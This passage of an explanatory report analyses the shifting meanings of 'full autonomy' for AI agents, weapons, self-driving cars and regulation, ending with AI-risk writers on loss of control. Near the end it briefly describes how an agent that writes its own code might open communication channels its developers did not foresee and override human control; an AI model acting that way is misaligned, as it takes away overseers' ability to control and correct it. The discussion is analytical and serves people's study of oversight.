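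Feng and colleagues bring capability back in when they propose a test for an agent's level. An evaluator runs the agent with no help, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. Otherwise the evaluator increases user involvement until the agent succeeds. But an agent can fail the first round either because its designers require a user's approval or because it isn't good enough to work alone. It gets a lower level in both cases, even though an agent that makes mistakes may still act without ever asking for help or approval. Feng and colleagues want independent bodies to certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. If a certificate were based on this test alone, people could take an incompetent agent for one that was deliberately restricted.

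Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, adapt the five user roles for regulated settings such as government offices. They add a separate scale for what an agent's tools and data allow it to affect, which runs from only working on text that people supply to making changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and final filings. They point out that whether people can reverse an action depends on the action itself, not on who approved it. They argue that the two scales constrain each other, because an agent that people rarely correct should have less power to do damage.

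Their observer, however, differs from the one in the original scale. At Safin and Balta's level 5, the human monitors the agent and can intervene, while the user at Feng and colleagues' level 5 can change the agent's course only by shutting it down. A company advertising a "level 5 agent" would therefore have to specify which scale it was using.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale merges the meanings most completely. With each level the agent can do more and people supervise it less, so the scale has no natural place for a capable system that is supervised, such as an airliner that lands itself while its pilots watch, or for a simple one that isn't, such as a landmine. The top level, a system "able to perform all tasks without oversight or control", could describe a system that doesn't need oversight or one that doesn't have any. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that full autonomy "entails the loss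 of the principal's control" (the principal is whoever the agent works for). That follows only on the second reading, because an agent that doesn't need supervision can still have a supervisor. However, they also rate an agent's impact, the complexity of its goals and the breadth of its abilities on three further scales, so a regulator who used all four would not depend on the autonomy level alone.

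Morris and colleagues connect capability to autonomy more loosely. They say more capable models make higher levels of autonomy possible, but people may still choose a lower one. ExxonMobil's two scales are based on the same idea, with capability setting an upper limit on permission.

### Scharre's three dimensions

Scharre abandoned the single scale and treated the three uses of "autonomy" he had found as separate dimensions: command, complexity and type of decision. These don't match capability, authority and oversight one to one. Command runs from a human in the loop to a human out of it, so it covers both authority and oversight. Complexity is the closest to capability but a poor guide to it, as the thermostat shows.

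Scharre also considers the type of decision a machine makes. His toaster and his mine both have a human out of the loop, but a mistake by the toaster only ruins a slice of bread. So knowing that nobody oversees a machine isn't enough to judge how dangerous it is.

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) applies this to single weapons. An attack includes finding, tracking and identifying possible targets, choosing among them, aiming, deciding when to fire, homing in and detonating. A missile can home in by itself on a target that a pilot has chosen. If it is called autonomous without naming the function, readers can't tell whether the missile or the pilot chose the target.

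Scharre suggested replacing "full autonomy" with "operationally-relevant autonomy", meaning enough autonomy to get the job done. He thought some large drones already met that standard in 2015. They could take off, land and fly between points on their own, while a person oversaw the operation and made the mission decisions. The standard is more practical, but someone still has to decide what the job includes.

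### Why the car standard avoids "autonomous"

The six familiar levels for self-driving cars come from SAE J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise these levels and modelled their own on them. At Level 0 the driver does everything. At Level 1 the car helps with one part of the driving, and at Level 2 it helps with several at once, but the driver must stay engaged. At Level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. At Level 4 it needs no driver under specific conditions, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere.

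The 2021 version of J3016 advises against the word "autonomous" and explains why. Robotics researchers originally used it for systems with both the ability and the authority to make decisions independently. People then broadened it to cover everything an automated system does. Some now reserve it for Level 5, others apply it to every level, and some American states' laws draw the line at about Level 3. The word also leaves unclear whether a car depends on outside help, such as data received by radio. And if autonomy means self-government, even the most advanced car isn't autonomous, because it follows its programming and goes where its user tells it.

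The standard therefore calls Level 5 "full driving automation". The new name makes clear that the subject is driving and not the choice of destination, but it doesn't separate the other meanings. The driver's duty to supervise changes between Levels 2 and 3, whereas the step from Level 4 to Level 5 is a change in capability, because it concerns the range of conditions the car can handle. The level also depends on how the manufacturer intends a feature to be used, so a car that drives very well is still at Level 2 if its maker designed it for a driver who watches the road throughout.

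### The Pentagon's directive on weapons

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines autonomous weapons as those that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator", and explicitly includes ones that an operator supervises and can override. Its glossary has no entry for "fully autonomous". The Congressional Research Service gives "human out of the loop" and "full autonomy" as other names for autonomous weapons, but neither term fits the supervised ones.

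Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the 2012 version said "human operator" while the new version says only "operator". The change makes little practical difference to the definition, because the glossary describes an operator as a person.

The opposite category is the semi-autonomous weapon, which is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and home in, as long as the operator chooses the targets. The operator can pick a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not "any tank of this model", because a drone with that instruction would be selecting its own targets. The main boundary is therefore one of authority, and the directive ties it to one function, selecting targets, as Scharre recommended.

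Capability also matters a little, because a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous even when its operators use only the semi-autonomous one. Oversight has its own subcategory, supervised weapons, which must let operators end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Many rules on human oversight don't require that operators be able to intervene in time.

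Senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces receive it. Supervised weapons are exempt if they defend bases or crewed vehicles against very fast or large-scale attacks by shooting at objects, such as incoming missiles. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that have a supervised mode of this kind. The directive doesn't cover mines, although they are among the oldest weapons that go off with nobody watching.

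The directive requires all the weapons it covers to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander might exercise that judgement by choosing when, where and against what to use the weapon.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act defines an AI system, in part, as a machine-based system designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". Recital 12, part of the explanatory text before the articles, explains this as some independence of action from human involvement and some capability to operate without human intervention. Independence from involvement might mean that nobody has to approve the system's actions, which concerns authority, or that nobody is watching them, which concerns oversight. The second part of the explanation is about capability, so the Act's phrase covers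 all three senses.

This causes little trouble in Article 3(1), because "varying levels" requires so little autonomy that the definition covers almost any AI product. It causes more in Article 14, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, context and level of autonomy. That rule makes sense only if autonomy means what a system can do, or may do, by itself, because if it meant the absence of oversight, the rule would require the most oversight for the systems that have the least.

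Article 14 is clearer about oversight than about autonomy. Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The list doesn't include having enough time to intervene, though a regulator could argue that oversight which comes too late is not "effective", as the article requires. For some uses of biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which limits the system's authority as well as adding oversight.

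None of this applies to weapons, because the Act excludes defence entirely (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*).

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and "fully autonomous weapons"

In early 2026 the phrase became part of a legal fight. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, insisted that the military be able to use them for "all lawful purposes", according to Briefly's *Anthropic's autonomous weapons stance could prove out of step with modern war*. He gave the company a deadline to comply, and the Pentagon later labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

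Anthropic publicly defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". This definition is narrower than the Pentagon's because it requires both that the machine has the authority to choose targets and that no human oversees it.

| Weapon | Directive 3000.09 | Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|---|
| A missile homes in on a ship that an operator picked | Semi-autonomous | Not fully autonomous |
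| A gun picks out and shoots down incoming rockets, and an operator can stop it | Autonomous | Not fully autonomous, if the operator counts as being in the loop |
| A drone searches an area and attacks any tank of one model, and nobody can call it back | Autonomous | Fully autonomous |

The two definitions differ most over the gun. A system like C-RAM is even harder to classify, because its operator may have half a second to overrule it. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether such an operator is in the loop or only nominally so.

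Anthropic's reasons involve the remaining sense, capability. It argued that today's AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but said they might one day prove critical to national defence and offered to help make the systems more reliable. It therefore objects to giving a machine this authority before it has the capability, and might drop the objection if the technology improved. Anthropic also objected to deploying fully autonomous weapons "without proper oversight". It is unclear what proper oversight would be, because by Anthropic's own definition these weapons have no human in the loop. It could mean testing and rules of use. If it means a human supervisor, Anthropic had shifted towards the Pentagon's definition.

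Other people's paraphrases of the red line change its meaning further. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) described the weapons as selecting and engaging targets with no human involvement. Read literally, that might exempt a weapon because a soldier launched it. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy's Safeguard* (2026), the contract terms Anthropic proposed would have kept a human in the "kill chain", the sequence of decisions that leads to a lethal strike. That could mean someone who approves every strike or only the list of possible targets. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026) said that Claude could not "kill without a human hand", which sounds like it requires a person to approve each strike and would rule out the supervised gun as well.

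Hegseth's phrase, "all lawful purposes", concerns who decides what the military may let a machine do, which isn't autonomy in any of the three senses. Hegseth wanted the government to decide, within the law, whereas Anthropic wanted its contract to set a further limit. Constantin's *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (2026) supports this reading, reporting that emails released by a court show a fight over guardrails rather than access. Under the Pentagon's position, the military could use any of the three weapons in the table, however capable or closely supervised, provided that the use was lawful.

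The Pentagon may also have changed its policy on human judgement. Human Rights Watch reported that a January 2026 memo on AI had apparently removed the requirement for operators to be able to exercise such judgement. If so, officials could no longer rely on that part of the 2023 directive to reassure the public.

Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the supply-chain label was unlawful retaliation and that Anthropic had not received due process, according to a CNN report quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026). *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that on September 25 an appeals court upheld the company's blacklisting from military contracts. Judge Lin's reasons concerned free speech and fair procedure, not the meaning of "fully autonomous".

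A shared definition would have clarified the dispute but not ended it. If both sides had adopted the directive's wording, Anthropic would have had to say whether its refusal covered a supervised gun that shoots down rockets. Anthropic would still have refused to supply the drone that nobody can call back, and the Pentagon would still have wanted to make that decision itself.

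## In which sense do historians call full autonomy a myth?

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who should set the limits on fully autonomous weapons, but neither doubted that someone could build them. Mindell's *Our Robots, Ourselves* calls full autonomy a myth, but most of his argument is about what people do with capable machines once they start to rely on them, rather than whether such machines can exist.

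In a talk at Google shortly after the book came out, Mindell read out its three myths. The myth of linear progress, which he attributes to Peter Singer among others, is the belief that technology moves from machines people operate directly, to machines they operate remotely, to machines that run themselves. The myth of replacement is the belief that machines take over human jobs one for one. The myth of full autonomy, as he worded it in the talk, is the belief that robots "should" operate entirely on their own, whereas in the book it is the belief that they "can". These are different beliefs, and he argues against both.

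He had once believed in linear progress himself. In the late 1980s he joined a laboratory at Woods Hole, an oceanographic institute in Massachusetts, where everyone expected remote-controlled vehicles to replace crewed submarines, and autonomous vehicles to replace remote-controlled ones. Instead, the three types became more alike. Some of the newest vehicles switch between remote control and autonomy, and Alvin, a submarine that carries three people, received software that engineers had written for uncrewed vehicles.

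His case against full autonomy combines three claims that each need different evidence: a conceptual claim about what makes a machine useful, a historical claim about what engineers have done, and a normative claim about what they should do.

### "A useless machine"

Mindell's conceptual claim is that a machine which works entirely independently of human direction is "a useless machine". He used to joke that only a rock is truly autonomous, until geologists reminded him that its surroundings shape even a rock. He argues that any apparently autonomous system has a "wrapper of human control" that makes it useful. For example, a robot may map the seabed for a day or two with nobody steering it, but people choose the area, launch the robot and wait on the ship for its data.

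Mindell's claim that full autonomy is a myth is hard to disprove, because human control can be defined so broadly. He counts programming as a kind of human direction, since programmers put their intentions into software that runs later. One car in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a Pentagon-sponsored race for driverless vehicles, had a file of 1,300 settings that people had to enter by hand. If settings entered before the race count as human control, then every machine ever built is under human control, and no discovery could count against the claim.

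If only human control during operation counts, the claim that full autonomy is a myth can be tested, and it is false for some machines. Mindell himself gives the landmine as an example of an old autonomous weapon. Soldiers decide where to bury it, and after that nobody directs it.

The broad reading is therefore irrefutable only because it rules nothing out. A machine could do its whole job unaided, make every decision without approval and run where nobody could stop it, and it would still have a wrapper. Mindell says that a car which overrides its driver shifts the judgement of what is dangerous to "a group of people sitting around the table six months before". Those people have limited the car's authority, perhaps well, but they do not oversee it, because they aren't there when it reaches a flooded road.

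Nor does "useless" mean harmless. A mine left over from a forgotten war is no use to anyone and can still kill a farmer.

The claim works better as a prompt for questions about people. Mindell asks where they are, who they are, what they are doing and when, rather than whether a system is autonomous. For the invoice agent, the owner is in bed, the bookkeeper will read the log on Friday, and the supplier last looked at the settings in March. Someone who knows this can judge the risk without deciding whether the agent is autonomous.

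### From the laboratory to the field

Mindell claims that historically, engineers have first imagined full autonomy and then limited it when they put the machine to work. He told IEEE Spectrum that the book has 30 to 40 examples and that in every one "autonomy gets tempered by human judgment and experience".

The engineers of the Apollo computer imagined an interface with two buttons, one to go to the Moon and one to come home, but they ended up building a rich set of controls. Mindell found that just before the first landing, Neil Armstrong moved the computer to a less automated mode, in which it still flew the lander in response to his hand controls. According to legend, he had switched it off and flown by hand.

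The designers of the American military's Predator drone also planned for it to fly without human assistance, but it ended up needing hundreds of people to operate it, Mindell says in Robohub's *On the future of human-centered robotics* (2017).

In these cases people mostly limited what the machine was allowed to do, or watched it more closely, without making it less capable. Some airlines have moved away from automatic landings, although the autopilot can still perform them. They prefer a display that projects guidance onto the pilot's view of the runway, so that the pilot flies every landing the same way in any weather. Mindell also says that Space Shuttle crews never used the shuttle's automatic landing system, which is slightly too strong, since the crew of the third flight left it on down to 125 feet.

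He said in 2015 that engineers had worked out "20 years ago" how to build an unmanned aircraft that takes off, flies somewhere and lands. By his account, full autonomy in the sense of capability had existed since about 1995, for that task and in empty sky. Engineers were "just beginning to think about" how to do the same from a busy airport, through airspace that others were using and over people's houses. That problem is partly one of capability under harder conditions, and partly that pilots, air traffic controllers and the people below all have a say in what may fly there.

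Mindell's 40 cases are limited evidence about machines that nobody has built yet. Even a random sample of that size could miss exceptions. If 7% of all systems didn't fit the pattern, there would still be about a one in 20 chance that 40 systems picked at random included no exception. The sample isn't random, because Mindell chose extreme environments, such as the deep sea and space, where machines are expensive and people have relied on robots for decades. He limits the claim to systems "where there are lives at stake", which excludes the thermostats and toasters that people have always left unattended. All the examples also date from before 2015.

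A better way to predict the future is to ask why people kept a role in each case and whether that reason would still apply if the machine improved.

| Case | Why people kept a role | Would a more capable machine remove the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Seabed robot searching for hot springs | It lacked context that the people on the ship had | Probably |
| The same robot | Its owners wanted to know where it was and what it was doing | No |
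| Airliner landings | Automatic landing was stressful for pilots and coped badly with surprises | Partly |
| Apollo landings | The astronauts wanted control | No |
| Uncrewed submersibles | Even a little contact with people made them more effective | No, and better communications strengthen it |

The first two reasons come from James Kinsey, an engineer who joined Mindell's old laboratory some 20 years after him. Kinsey tried to make an underwater robot follow faint chemical and thermal traces to their source on the sea floor. When it suddenly wandered off to the southwest, the people watching couldn't tell whether it had broken down or found something. "People like to know where their stuff is," Kinsey told Mindell, "especially when they pay a lot of money for it." A cleverer robot would make better turns, but they might be even harder to interpret. MIT News reports that fully automated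 submersibles became less useful because better communications made it easier to stay in touch with the vehicles.

The history is therefore a better reason to expect that people will want authority and oversight than to expect limits on what machines can do, but it doesn't guarantee that people will have either. Most of the machines Mindell describes were easier to oversee because they were few and slow, or had a large crew of specialists. The owner of the invoice firm also wants to know what her agent is doing, but she still signs 40 payments in a few minutes, which leaves little time to check each one.

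Mindell is modest about prediction. He told an audience at Google that his argument was empirical and "could be proven wrong" within 20 years. He told Robohub that the history of technology "does not predict the future", although he thinks a recurring pattern may have a deeper cause. MIT News quotes him as saying that he isn't arguing from first principles. The conceptual claim, however, is an argument from first principles, and nothing could prove it wrong because it rules out so little. Readers who meet the two together may wrongly treat the historical pattern as equally certain.

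### The "perfect five"

Mindell argues that the best systems keep people involved. He calls his ideal the "perfect five", after level five of Sheridan's ten-level scale, where the computer acts only if a person approves. He uses the term more loosely, for a system whose operator can turn the automation up or down to suit the situation. The operator must have the authority to decide how much control to hand over, and must understand the machine well enough to decide sensibly.

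His best illustration is a cargo helicopter that he worked on with Aurora Flight Sciences for the US Navy's research office. It could fly to a remote site, scan the ground with a laser and choose its own landing spot. Marines who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan were horrified when the engineers described it, because they pictured a ten-ton helicopter flying at them at 100 knots with nobody aboard. So the engineers gave the Marine on the ground a few simple commands, such as to abort, circle or pick another spot, and about a minute to use them. The Navy required that someone who wasn't a pilot could learn the system in 15 minutes. The helicopter could still land itself, but the person most at risk could now oversee the landing and had enough time to intervene. *The Wall Street Journal* nevertheless headlined its report "Navy Drones With a Mind of Their Own".

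Keeping people involved does not always mean automating less. In one Air France crash, ice blocked the speed sensors, and the automation shut off and handed everything to the pilots at once. Mindell blames that sudden handover. The computer could have held the plane steady while the pilots worked out what was wrong. He also rejects the idea that the most automated machine is the most advanced. Soviet spacecraft were more automated than Apollo, he told IEEE Spectrum, mainly because their analog computers were cruder and couldn't share control with a crew as flexibly.

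Unlike the claim about the wrapper, this claim could turn out to be false. Whether it is true depends on the job and on what "best" means. Mindell has at least two standards in mind, since he calls collaboration both more productive and more humane. If a machine did a job more safely without people, the two standards could conflict, and someone would have to choose between them. The claim also assumes that full autonomy is possible in some sense, because advising engineers against something they could never build would be pointless.

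### Three of the seven deadly myths

Bradshaw and colleagues discuss full autonomy under three of their seven myths, and each time they deny something different.

Myth 4 is that "autonomous systems are autonomous". The paper calls the term a misnomer because no machine or person can perform competently in every task and situation. A Navy SEAL seems highly autonomous but depends on a team, and the team depends on the rest of the Navy. This is a claim about capability, and it sets the highest possible standard. The claim is true, but it doesn't distinguish machines from people, since a robot that could do everything a SEAL does would still not count as autonomous.

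It comes with a more useful warning that software may perform superbly without supervision in the conditions its designers expected, then fail badly when those conditions change. People in charge who forget this may work on making the software more independent when its real weakness is that it does only one thing well.

Myth 5 is that full autonomy, once achieved, makes it unnecessary for people and machines to work together. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that this would be false even if full autonomy were achieved, because a colleague who does every task perfectly alone but can't coordinate with anyone else is a menace in a fast-moving team. They trace the belief to cases where it made sense. NASA designed its Remote Agent software to run distant spacecraft without human involvement, because radio signals took too long for anyone on Earth to deal with an emergency. Researchers then came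 to treat independence as the goal everywhere, and the US Navy hoped that it would allow large ships to sail with smaller crews.

Bradshaw and colleagues reply, in effect, that a machine's high capability doesn't determine how much authority it should have or how closely people should work with it. They are right, but how much this matters depends on the job, and they accept that some factory work needs hardly any human involvement. Almost all the most demanding deployments up to 2013 had experts in crucial roles, but that is a historical claim like Mindell's and has the same limits.

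Myth 7 is that full autonomy "is not only possible, but is always desirable". This combines two claims, so refuting either one refutes the myth. Nearly all the article's evidence is about desirability. A table compares the expected benefits of automation with what people experience. For instance, automation is supposed to free their attention, but it gives them more things to keep track of. The article also cites Woods and Hollnagel's "law of stretched systems", according to which people use any improvement to work harder and faster. If an agent saves the bookkeeper ten hours a week, the owner will probably fill them with other work.

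Bradshaw and colleagues say that full autonomy, in the simplistic sense that people usually give the term, is "barely possible", which is a much weaker claim than saying it is impossible. Their main reason for "barely" seems to be the demanding standard of myth 4.

Under myth 6, they also made a forecast about what machines can do. "For the foreseeable future", even the brightest machines would be limited "in the generality, if not the depth" of their reasoning, adaptability, social skills and senses. People would have broader abilities, so people and machines would need each other. This forecast can be tested, and for reasoning it has largely proved wrong. The same language model can now write software, summarise a contract and plan a journey, although nobody built it specifically for any of these jobs. The forecast has held up better for physical work. In October 2026 Robohub noted that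 no robot could yet reliably do the whole of a household's laundry, and that even folding was still a challenge.

Half the forecast no longer holds, which weakens the argument that teamwork is needed because people must supply the breadth that machines lack. It doesn't weaken the argument that people need to know what a machine is doing and what it will do next. A machine with broader abilities may be harder to predict than a narrow one.

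### No fully autonomous soldiers

In 2012 the Defense Science Board said that machines, like troops, are never fully autonomous. Mindell quotes this line, as do Bradshaw and colleagues. It is probably the neatest summary of the human-machine historians' position, and it is persuasive because everyone knows that soldiers take orders.

The comparison with soldiers works for authority, especially authority over goals, but hardly at all for capability or oversight. A trained soldier can do many things unaided, and a patrol that loses radio contact may go for hours without anyone being able to intervene. But soldiers have no right to choose their own war. Others set the mission and the rules, and can punish soldiers afterwards for departing from either.

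The claim that full autonomy is a myth is also less reassuring than it seems. Armies have military courts because soldiers under command sometimes disobey or commit crimes. A machine could be no more autonomous than a soldier and still do something terrible overnight.

The Board added that "all machines are supervised by humans to some degree". This claim about oversight is false of a landmine once the troops have left, unless burying the mine counts as supervising it. "To some degree" could cover anything from a finger on a switch to an annual inspection. The Board presented the claim as perhaps its most important message for commanders. It is sound as an instruction, because commanders should make sure that somebody supervises the machines they send out, but a commander who read it as a description might assume that somebody was already doing so.

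### Driverless taxis

In 2015 Mindell predicted that the fully driverless car would not be the most successful kind, partly because people would be uncomfortable handing control to a big, opaque corporation, according to MIT News. He told IEEE Spectrum that he expected such cars in niches like Disney World, college campuses and military bases. "Who has demonstrated a fully autonomous car that is safer?" he asked. At Google he said he had trouble imagining someone asleep in the back of a car as it barrelled down the highway.

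Waymo, which grew out of the Google project he was criticising, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to its safety data. In October, the head of its parent company, Alphabet, put the total above 300 million (观点新媒体, *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里*, 2026). *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) counts 15 American cities where it operates. Passengers do fall asleep, often enough that The Star covered it in *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026).

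His question about safety also has an answer now. By its own calculations, which exclude freeways, Waymo has had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The study found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, although Waymo's rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers.

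So the forecast that driverless cars would stay in niches was wrong about both capability and authority. The cars handle ordinary city traffic and choose their manoeuvres without anyone's approval. It is still unclear whether they will be the most successful kind. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and several other businesses, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million.

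Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, says in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that "there is no such thing as truly self-driving cars" because all of them have remote operators "babysitting them". When the power failed in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped and blocked the streets while they waited for responses from remote operators.

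The operators exist, but "babysitting" overstates how closely they attend to the cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February, for 3,000 cars. They answer questions the cars send rather than watching them continuously, and a car can reject the answer. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some staff could make a stopped car creep forward at 2 mph, but had done so only in training.

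Seven companies refused to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often their cars request remote help, according to the office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo's other figures, however, set an upper limit on how much help its cars could receive. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week. Even if the assistants were never idle, they could spend an average of less than two minutes on each ride. The cars therefore do most of their driving unaided, and Cummings is right only if "truly self-driving" means never needing any help, a standard that human drivers who phone a friend for directions would also fail.

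Mindell was partly right, in that people remain somewhere in the system and the software still meets unexpected situations. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep encountering situations they have no set response for. On November 5, 2026, three of them drove into a closed construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from all its freeways from November 11. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere but continued to provide more than half a million passenger trips a week on other streets. The state had limited the cars' authority much as Mindell's history would suggest, though only on freeways.

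His wrapper also exists here, made up of assistants, regulators and engineers, but it does not always amount to oversight. The Markey report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant had given the car wrong information. That car had requested help, but an assistant who waits for requests can't help a car that drives into a construction zone without detecting a problem.

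## In which sense do AI-risk writers warn of autonomy?

AI-risk writers warn of autonomy in two senses. Some warn against giving machines too much freedom, or **granted autonomy**. California granted this kind of freedom when it let Waymo's driverless cars onto its freeways, then withdrew it in November. Others warn of **taken autonomy**, which a machine gains without anyone's decision and which people may be unable to take back. A developer can prevent the first by refusing to grant it, but refusal is not enough to prevent the second.

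### What the writers mean by the word

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons. In 2015 he addressed a United Nations meeting in Geneva, partly to clear up what "autonomy" meant. He recalls in Issues in Science and Technology's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that he told the diplomats the weapons' autonomy was "exactly the same kind we give to chess programs". People write the chess program and start it, but the program picks the moves and decides which pieces to take. A weapon needs no self-awareness or evil intent to be autonomous in this way. This is autonomy in the sense of authority, because whoever launches the weapon lets it choose its targets from what its camera sees, without being able to know at launch what that will be.

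Russell's main fear is that if weapons don't need people to guide them, one person can launch as many as they can afford. He imagines a shipping container holding a million small armed drones, which wouldn't have to be very capable. He argues that a weapon that works 80% of the time meets military standards, and that an army worried about failures could send three. If the three fail independently, at least one will work about 99% of the time. But if a failure means hitting a bystander, sending three also triples the expected number of bystanders hit.

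In evidence to the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023), Russell complained that the British government defined "autonomous" too narrowly. It reserved the word for machines that can accept "higher-level intent", and called most of what other countries mean by autonomous weapons "automated". Britain had therefore renounced only weapons that might never exist. Michael Fallon, then defence secretary, wrote in 2016 that fully autonomous systems "do not yet exist", although Russell held that all the component technologies had existed by 2015. Fallon judged autonomy by a demanding standard of capability, while Russell judged it by who picks the target.

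In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues (2023) define autonomous AI by its capability, as "systems that can pursue goals and act in the world". They describe GPT-4 as non-autonomous, but note that people quickly adapted it to browse the web and to design and run chemistry experiments. They later urge governments to be ready to restrict AI systems' "autonomy in key societal roles". Here "autonomy" has to mean authority, because keeping a system out of a bank or a ministry doesn't make it less capable. The advice would read just as well with "authority" instead.

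In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) also use "autonomy" to mean capability, but a much higher level of it. They are concerned with agents that can plan, act and pursue goals by themselves in almost every task a person can do.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, has a glossary entry for human autonomy but none for machine autonomy. It defines "autonomous planning" as the ability to develop and carry out multi-step strategies with little or no human guidance. Its definition of an "AI agent", however, describes a system that pursues goals "with little to no human oversight", so a very capable program under close supervision might not qualify.

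AI-risk writers call the danger "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Loss of control combines an absence of oversight with people's inability to restore it. A toaster in an empty kitchen has no oversight, but it is not out of control, because someone can come home and unplug it.

In its 2026 statement on fully autonomous weapons, Anthropic, one of the leading laboratories, used "autonomous" to mean both having authority and lacking oversight. Like Russell, it objected to something an army would decide to do.

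### Control that people cede

Mitchell and colleagues also object to a decision that developers make about how much of a program's operation to leave to the language model inside it. They rank AI agents by this amount.

| Type of agent | What the model controls | What it might do with invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Write a summary of an invoice |
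| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program follows | Sort invoices into "pay" and "query" |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | Choose the payment tool and fill in the amount |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop | Work through the day's invoices until none are left |
| Fully autonomous agent | The code, which it writes and runs | Write a new payment program and run it |

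Mitchell and colleagues then collected statements about agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and the news, sorted them under 14 values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how rising levels of autonomy affect each value. Some problems are present at every level because they come from the model, which may produce convincing falsehoods. Giving the agent more control can make these problems worse. An inaccurate router misdirects one invoice, while a multi-step agent can base further steps on its first mistake. For efficiency and helpfulness, higher levels bring larger benefits and risks. For privacy, safety and security, they conclude that the risk simply grows.

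Security best illustrates why Mitchell and colleagues object to agents at the top level of autonomy. At the first four levels, developers control which code the agent can use and can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent at the top level writes its own code, so it may create a way to communicate that the developers never thought of. Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit" in such agents and many foreseeable harms, so they recommend semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control.

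Mitchell and colleagues are concerned throughout with autonomy that people grant to AI agents. Their central claim is that risk grows with the control "a user cedes". This doesn't require an agent to have wishes of its own, and they doubt that AI agents have beliefs or desires in the usual sense. They do mention that an agent free to write any code might override human control, but their remedy is for developers not to build such an agent.

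Their definition of the top level is too inconsistent to support their argument. In the text, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints". The table of levels omits the constraints and lists the system as being in control. An agent that writes and runs code on a sealed test computer while a programmer watches is therefore fully autonomous according to the table but not the text. Because the table bases control on what the model can do, a ban that used the table's definition would cover ordinary programming tools.

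The claim that risk rises with each level is plausible if everything else stays the same, but Mitchell and colleagues base it on reasoning rather than accident counts at each level. A router that chooses between "launch" and "wait" in a missile silo is more dangerous than a fully autonomous agent on a sealed computer. Their own historical example is from 1980, when computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. This example supports keeping people in charge of irreversible decisions, but it doesn't show that risk rises with autonomy, because the computers were not writing their own code.

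Ceding control can sometimes reduce a risk. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) draws on work by Yampolskiy to describe a trade-off. A system that follows every request literally will also follow harmful or badly worded ones, so developers may give it more freedom to interpret what people want. If the owner of the invoice firm tells her agent to pay all overdue bills today, a literal agent will pay one she is disputing, while an agent with some discretion might ask first.

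Mitchell and colleagues also respond to supporters of full autonomy, some of whom hope it would help explain human intelligence or compensate for human error. Totschnig, whom they cite, has argued that artificial general intelligence would be fully autonomous. If so, developers could not build it without breaking the proposed rule. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should always keep some control over such a system. This gives developers a goal, but it doesn't refute Totschnig's claim that the system would be fully autonomous.

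### Freedom that a machine takes

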